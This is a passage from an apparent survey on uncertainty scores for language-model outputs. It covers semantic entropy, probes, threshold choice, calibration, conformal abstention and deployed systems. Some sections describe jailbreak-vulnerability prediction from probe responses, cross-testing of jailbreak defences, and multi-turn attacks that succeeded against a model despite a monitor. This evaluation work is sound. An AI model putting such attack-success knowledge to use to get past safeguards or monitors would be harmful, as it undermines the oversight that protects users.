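Jin and colleagues tested the theory on two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, with 50 text prompts. Both losses fell over 80 optimisation steps, as any loss should. The more interesting result is that their gradients, the directions in which each loss increases fastest, had a cosine similarity above 0.93, where 1 means identical directions. But the study includes no unrelated third loss for comparison, so the similarity may be a general feature of these models.

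Their best evidence comes from testing methods for one problem on the other. Two methods designed to reduce hallucination cut the success rate of attacks by 40 to 52 percentage points, and two defences against jailbreaks raised the share of correct answers on tests of visual hallucination by 11 to 15 points. This shows that one intervention can help with both problems, but it does not prove that they have a common cause. For example, an instruction to examine the input carefully could improve factual answers and also prompt more refusals. The study does not report how often the protected models refused harmless requests.

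The study also models hallucination as the result of an optimiser perturbing the input, whereas the confabulations that semantic entropy detects arise from ordinary questions when the model lacks the answer. Because the study doesn't measure entropy, it would not show that an entropy score for one failure works for the other, even if its theory were right.

### Predicting which models are vulnerable

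The SENTRY results allow a rough check of whether an uncertainty score predicts vulnerability. Across the eight models, the score on direct harmful requests has a rank correlation of 0.56 with the share of those requests that the model did not refuse. With only eight models, a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. Llama 3.2 scored higher than the DeepSeek model (0.19 against 0.16), yet it refused all 50 requests while the DeepSeek model refused three.

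Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict vulnerability from similarities between models' responses. Like the Adversarial Vulnerability Quality Index, their method relies on distances, but it needs only the text of the responses and not the model's activations. It works as follows:

1. Put the same set of test prompts, called probes, to many models and turn each response into an embedding.
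2. For each pair of models, measure the distance between their embeddings for every probe, and take the root mean square. With two probes and distances of 0.3 and 0.4, the result is 0.35.
3. Place the models on a map with eight dimensions that preserves these distances as well as possible.
4. Predict a new model's attack success rate from its position among models whose rates are already known.

The researchers used 79 models, from small open ones to commercial systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of 200 trials, they used 50 models to predict the vulnerability of the other 29 and identify the most vulnerable quarter, as judged by a full evaluation with 2,622 prompts. With 50 probes, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.87, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. It rose to 0.94 when they combined the map with the success rate of the 50 probes.

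With 50 probes, the directly observed success rate had a weight of 84% in that combined prediction, and the map had 16%. With a single probe, the weights were 17% and 83%, so the map is most useful when a tester can ask only a few questions. The map also worked with harmless probes, which predicted vulnerability about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester could screen a new model without asking it for anything dangerous.

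The method requires a large group of fully tested models. Its definition of success is also crude. In the main results, an attack counted as successful if the response was at least ten characters long and contained none of 30 refusal phrases, although the success rates correlated well (0.86) with those from a language model acting as judge.

A single success rate also does not capture every kind of vulnerability. Helm and colleagues used single prompts. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 and OLMo 3.1 both refused all 100 single prompts, but attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded 76% of the time against DeepSeek-R1, even with a monitor watching for them, and only 5% of the time against OLMo 3.1.

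Helm and colleagues did not include an entropy score in their comparison, so their results do not show that behavioural geometry predicts vulnerability better than entropy does. It would be easy to test this on the open models in their collection by calculating the average entropy of each model's responses to the same probes. The entropy score would be useful only if it predicted vulnerability better than a count of how many of the 50 probes succeeded.

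## Choosing a threshold and acting on the score

A score is useful only if someone acts on it, for example by withholding an answer, sending it to a person or passing the question to a stronger model. Each of these actions needs a threshold. The AUROC does not provide one, because it summarises performance across all thresholds and ignores how common errors are and how serious they are.

### Weighing misses against false alarms

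A miss is a bad answer that the system lets through, and a false alarm is a good answer that it flags. If p is the probability that an answer is bad, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, flagging is cheaper when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $20 and a miss costs $180, the system should flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If a miss also costs $20, the threshold rises to 50%.

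Entropy is not a probability, so this rule does not apply to it directly. A developer can instead use a set of labelled answers to add up the losses at each possible threshold, then choose the threshold with the lowest total. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountable AI applications, stresses that no threshold is universal and that each deployment needs its own labelled data. The developer must then measure error rates on answers that were not used to choose the threshold. *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), for example, sets a threshold for each model on development questions before running 3,000 test questions.

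Ready-made cutoffs can miss split verdicts. A HackerNoon tutorial on moderating user posts flags a post if the entropy of five verdicts exceeds 1.0 bit. A post that the model labels safe three times and a violation twice has an entropy of 0.97 bits, so it isn't flagged. Cutoffs also transfer poorly between models. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an average semantic entropy of 0.058 for GPT-5.4 and about 0.9 or more for small local models, so a cutoff suited to the small models would flag almost nothing from GPT-5.4.

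A false alarm from a detector of machine-written text may lead to a false accusation. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector of machine-written peer reviews, can refer a review to a person when its confidence is below 0.80. It then classifies 79% of reviews itself, with 94.7% accuracy.

### Why the same detector can be mostly right or mostly wrong

Suppose a detector catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 30% of good ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 answers.

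| Bad answers | Bad answers flagged | Good answers flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged answers that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (40%) | 320 | 180 | 64% | 16% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 270 | 23% | 3% |
| 1 (0.1%) | 0.8 | 300 | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The detector is equally good in every row, but a smaller share of its alarms are correct as bad cases become rarer. If a developer switches to a more accurate model, most alarms may therefore be false. The last row is closer to what a service faces when looking for attacks among ordinary prompts, where a detector with a 30% false alarm rate would be useless.

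A false-alarm rate of 30% is not unusual in published work. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) set it as a ceiling and caught 66% to 88% of hallucinations on three question sets. The paper adds that anyone using this ceiling must check it against local needs and the harm from unnecessary warnings.

### Selective answering

In selective answering, the system withholds its most uncertain answers. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers. The table ranks ten hypothetical answers from lowest to highest entropy, and each row shows the result of keeping that answer and all those above it.

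| Coverage | Entropy of the last answer kept (nats) | Is that answer right? | Accuracy of all answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | Yes | 100% |
| 20% | 0.33 | Yes | 100% |
| 30% | 0.50 | Yes | 100% |
| 40% | 0.61 | No | 75% |
| 50% | 0.64 | Yes | 80% |
| 60% | 0.69 | Yes | 83% |
| 70% | 0.80 | Yes | 86% |
| 80% | 1.03 | No | 75% |
| 90% | 1.37 | Yes | 78% |
| 100% | 2.30 | No | 70% |

If a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, the best choice is to keep seven answers, which gives one miss and one false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad, it is better to keep only three, even though this withholds four right answers. A stricter threshold can lower accuracy. Reducing coverage from 70% to 40% lowers it from 86% to 75%, because one of the wrong answers has fairly low entropy.

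The area under the rejection-accuracy curve, or AURAC, is the average accuracy over all levels of coverage. Farquhar and colleagues report it alongside AUROC. In this example the AURAC is 0.85, compared with an average of 0.70 for withholding answers at random and 0.94 for a perfect ranking. The AURAC depends heavily on the model's accuracy, since a model that is right 95% of the time would have an AURAC of about 0.95 even with a useless score. It is therefore a fair way to compare scores only if they rank the same answers.

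*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested selective answering on 706 questions about medical images. The study sampled 15 answers to each question and rejected questions with an entropy above 0.3. It used base-10 logarithms, so the threshold equals 0.69 nats. A question whose answers split 9 to 6 is still accepted. The last two rows of the table follow from the paper's published counts.

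| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the filter | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Coverage with the filter | 47% | 71% |
| Accuracy with the filter | 76.3% | 68.3% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 77% | 50% |
| Right answers rejected | 30% | 12% |

The paper gives 63.8% for GPT-4.1 with the filter, but its separate results for the two datasets and its stated gain of 13.5 points imply 68.3%. The same cutoff was much stricter for one model than for the other, and Wienholt and colleagues advise calibrating it for each model.

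Much of the improvement came from rejecting questions about abnormalities. On the larger dataset, GPT-4o was right on 70% to 82% of questions about the type of scan, the imaging plane and the organ, but on only 14% of questions about abnormalities. The filter rejected 114 of the 125 abnormality questions. Refusing all of them would have given 74% accuracy at 75% coverage, compared with 79% at 61% for the entropy filter. For GPT-4.1, the filter lowered accuracy on abnormalities from 12.8% to 9.7%. Abnormality questions matter most for diagnosis, so the overall accuracy overstates the filter's usefulness to a radiologist.

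### Turning a score into a probability

A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency of correct answers, so that 60% of answers scored 0.6 are right. A developer can calibrate entropy by grouping labelled answers into entropy bands and measuring the error rate in each. If 30 of the 200 answers with entropies between 0.5 and 0.8 nats are wrong, a new answer in that band has an estimated 15% chance of being wrong. The developer can then apply the cost rule to this estimate.

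*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example that uses a model's stated confidence. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave a wrong answer to a legal question about domestic violence, with a stated confidence of 90%. Calibration lowered this to 69.6%, just under the threshold of 70.2%, so the system deferred to a person.

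A score can be well calibrated without being useful. If a model is right 81% of the time, giving every answer a score of 0.81 is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar problem when they asked a small model to rate its own answers. The ratings had an average calibration error of only 0.07, compared with 0.22 for a trained probe. But they took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, and a threshold of 0.5 accepted almost every answer, of which 82% were right. At the same threshold, the probe accepted about 65% of answers, and 95% of those were right.

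Recalibrating a probe can correct its probabilities but cannot improve a poor ranking of answers. The probe's advantage may also be specific to one task, since over 98% of the answers were to SQuAD questions. On the 164 answers to TruthfulQA questions, its AUROC was only 0.62.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal methods choose a threshold that limits future errors without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, use one to decide when a model should decline to answer. Their own score counts how many sampled answers match the main one, but the procedure also works with entropy:

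1. Collect n questions with known answers, and score the model's answer to each.
2. Choose the highest acceptable error rate, α.
3. For each threshold, count the questions that the system would answer wrongly, W.
4. Use the most permissive threshold for which (W + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 199 questions and an α of 5%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly. With fewer than 19 questions, no threshold meets the condition, so the system must decline every question.

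The guarantee is that a new question will receive a wrong answer with a probability of at most α. This probability is calculated over all questions, including those the system declines. If the system answers 20% of questions, and 5% of all questions receive a wrong answer, a quarter of its answers are wrong. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a worse threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues describe stricter versions that hold with high probability for the set actually used.

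Errors that a model repeats every time do not invalidate the guarantee, but they can force the system to decline many or even all questions. If 8% of questions produce the same wrong answer in every sample, those answers have zero entropy, so the system can keep errors below 5% with an entropy threshold only by declining every question.

### When the guarantee fails

The proof assumes that the calibration questions and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. New users or topics can break this assumption. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones, and reports that this stayed closer to the target rate than the standard method did when the subject changed.

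The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the software settings change. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied a version that returns a set of possible answers, which should include the right one 90% of the time. They ran eight small models on difficult multiple-choice questions, at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5. The sets included the right answer 90% of the time when they had calibrated with the same settings, but an average of 64% of the time when they had calibrated with other precisions and temperatures, and 51% with the worst setting.

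A change in temperature alone can cause this. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.8 at temperature 1, and the set includes every answer above 0.1. At temperature 0.5, the right answer's probability falls to 0.06, so the set excludes it. Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate under every setting the service might use and keep the most cautious threshold. This restored the 90% rate in nearly all cases but made the sets larger.

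*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes another failure, in which developers calibrate a model on its own and then let it read other models' answers. Even though the questions are the same, the model may conform to a wrong majority. Developers should therefore recalibrate after any change to the model, its settings or its role, and regularly label a sample of live answers to detect changes in what users ask.

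### Comparing access, cost and delay

| Method | Access needed | Labelled answers needed for | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy or surprisal from one run | Token probabilities | Setting the threshold | Almost none |
| Probe | Internal activations | Training (except entropy probes) and setting the threshold | Small |
| Classifier that reads the question and answer | Text only | Training and setting the threshold | One run of a small model |
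| Semantic entropy from repeated sampling | Text only | Setting the threshold | About ten times that of one answer |

The choice of score often depends on whether token probabilities are available. None of the services tested in *Beyond Self-Knowledge* returned usable ones. Where they are available, performance depends on which tokens are included. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, the average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 over the answer itself and 0.64 over the whole output, which included formatting. Their text-only classifiers also reached 0.80.

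Wienholt and colleagues estimated that semantic entropy cost $0.72 per question with GPT-4o and took about six seconds with the requests running in parallel. Comparing the answers accounted for $0.61 of this, because they tested every pair of the 15 answers in both directions, which took 210 tests. If all 15 agree, comparing each answer only with the first member of each group would take 28 tests and reduce the total cost to about $0.19. However, this would add delay because some tests would have to wait for others.

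If users see the text as the model writes it, a warning may come too late. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures this delay in tokens. At the same false alarm rate, its detector took 11 to 13 tokens to flag a hallucination, while a simpler one took 31, counting only the hallucinations that each detected. *HALP* (2026) uses probes to warn of hallucinations before a vision-language model writes anything. At the balanced settings the paper recommends, the probes detected 57% to 71% of hallucinations, but only about half of the warnings were right.

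### Evidence from deployed systems

Published evidence from live use is scarce. The two best-documented deployments from 2025 and 2026 both withhold some answers, but neither uses entropy to decide which.

The bank Capital One uses a probe in a system that answers its customer-support agents' questions from internal documents. Huang, Datla and colleagues (2025) report in *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* that they rejected repeated sampling because of its cost and delay. Their probe had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for a score based on token probabilities. The probe took about 0.2 seconds on average, or 0.13 when it read activations from a middle layer.

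Without the filter, 90% of answers were right. At a threshold of 0.5, the system withheld 29.9% of answers, and 95% of the rest were right. For every 1,000 answers, it therefore withheld roughly 240 right ones and 60 wrong ones. A threshold of 0.1 would have withheld about 100 right and 45 wrong answers, so the 0.5 threshold withheld some 140 more right answers to remove about 15 more wrong ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with withholding a right one, which Huang and colleagues do not quantify. The figures come from answers that experts labelled afterwards, and do not measure whether agents or customers were better off.

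AVA, the World Bank's AI research assistant, declines to answer when its library of reports does not contain enough evidence. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) followed 2,259 registered users in 116 countries for five months. Sustained use was associated with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved per week, and interviewees said that refusals that came with explanations helped them understand what the system covered. Users made only 3,797 queries, fewer than two each on average, so the time savings apply to the minority who kept using AVA. The study does not isolate the effect of the refusals.

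Using simulations, *Pinocchio* (2026) calculates that reviewing the least confident half of a model's answers to financial questions would catch 83% of the errors. Raising accuracy to 95% would require people to review 78% to 79% of the answers, which would save little work compared with reviewing them all.

### What a published score should state

The radiology study by Wienholt and colleagues reports most of what a reader needs to judge or reuse a score. The table uses it as an example and shows where details are missing.

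| What to state | In the radiology study |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-4o of 13 May 2024 and GPT-4.1 of 14 April 2025 |
| Temperature | 1.0 for the samples, 0.1 for the answer that was graded |
| Number of samples | 15 |
| Grouping method | The same model tested every pair for entailment in both directions |
| Formula and units | Entropy of the group frequencies, with base-10 logarithms |
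| Source of the labels | A trained medical student, with radiologists deciding uncertain cases |
| Baselines | Accuracy without the filter; no rival score and no rule based on question type |
| Threshold and how it was chosen | 0.3 and 0.6, about a quarter and a half of the maximum; not set from costs or on separate data |
| Error rates | Accuracy and coverage at each threshold; readers must calculate the shares of wrong and right answers rejected |
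| Share of bad answers in the test | 48% for GPT-4o and 45% for GPT-4.1 |
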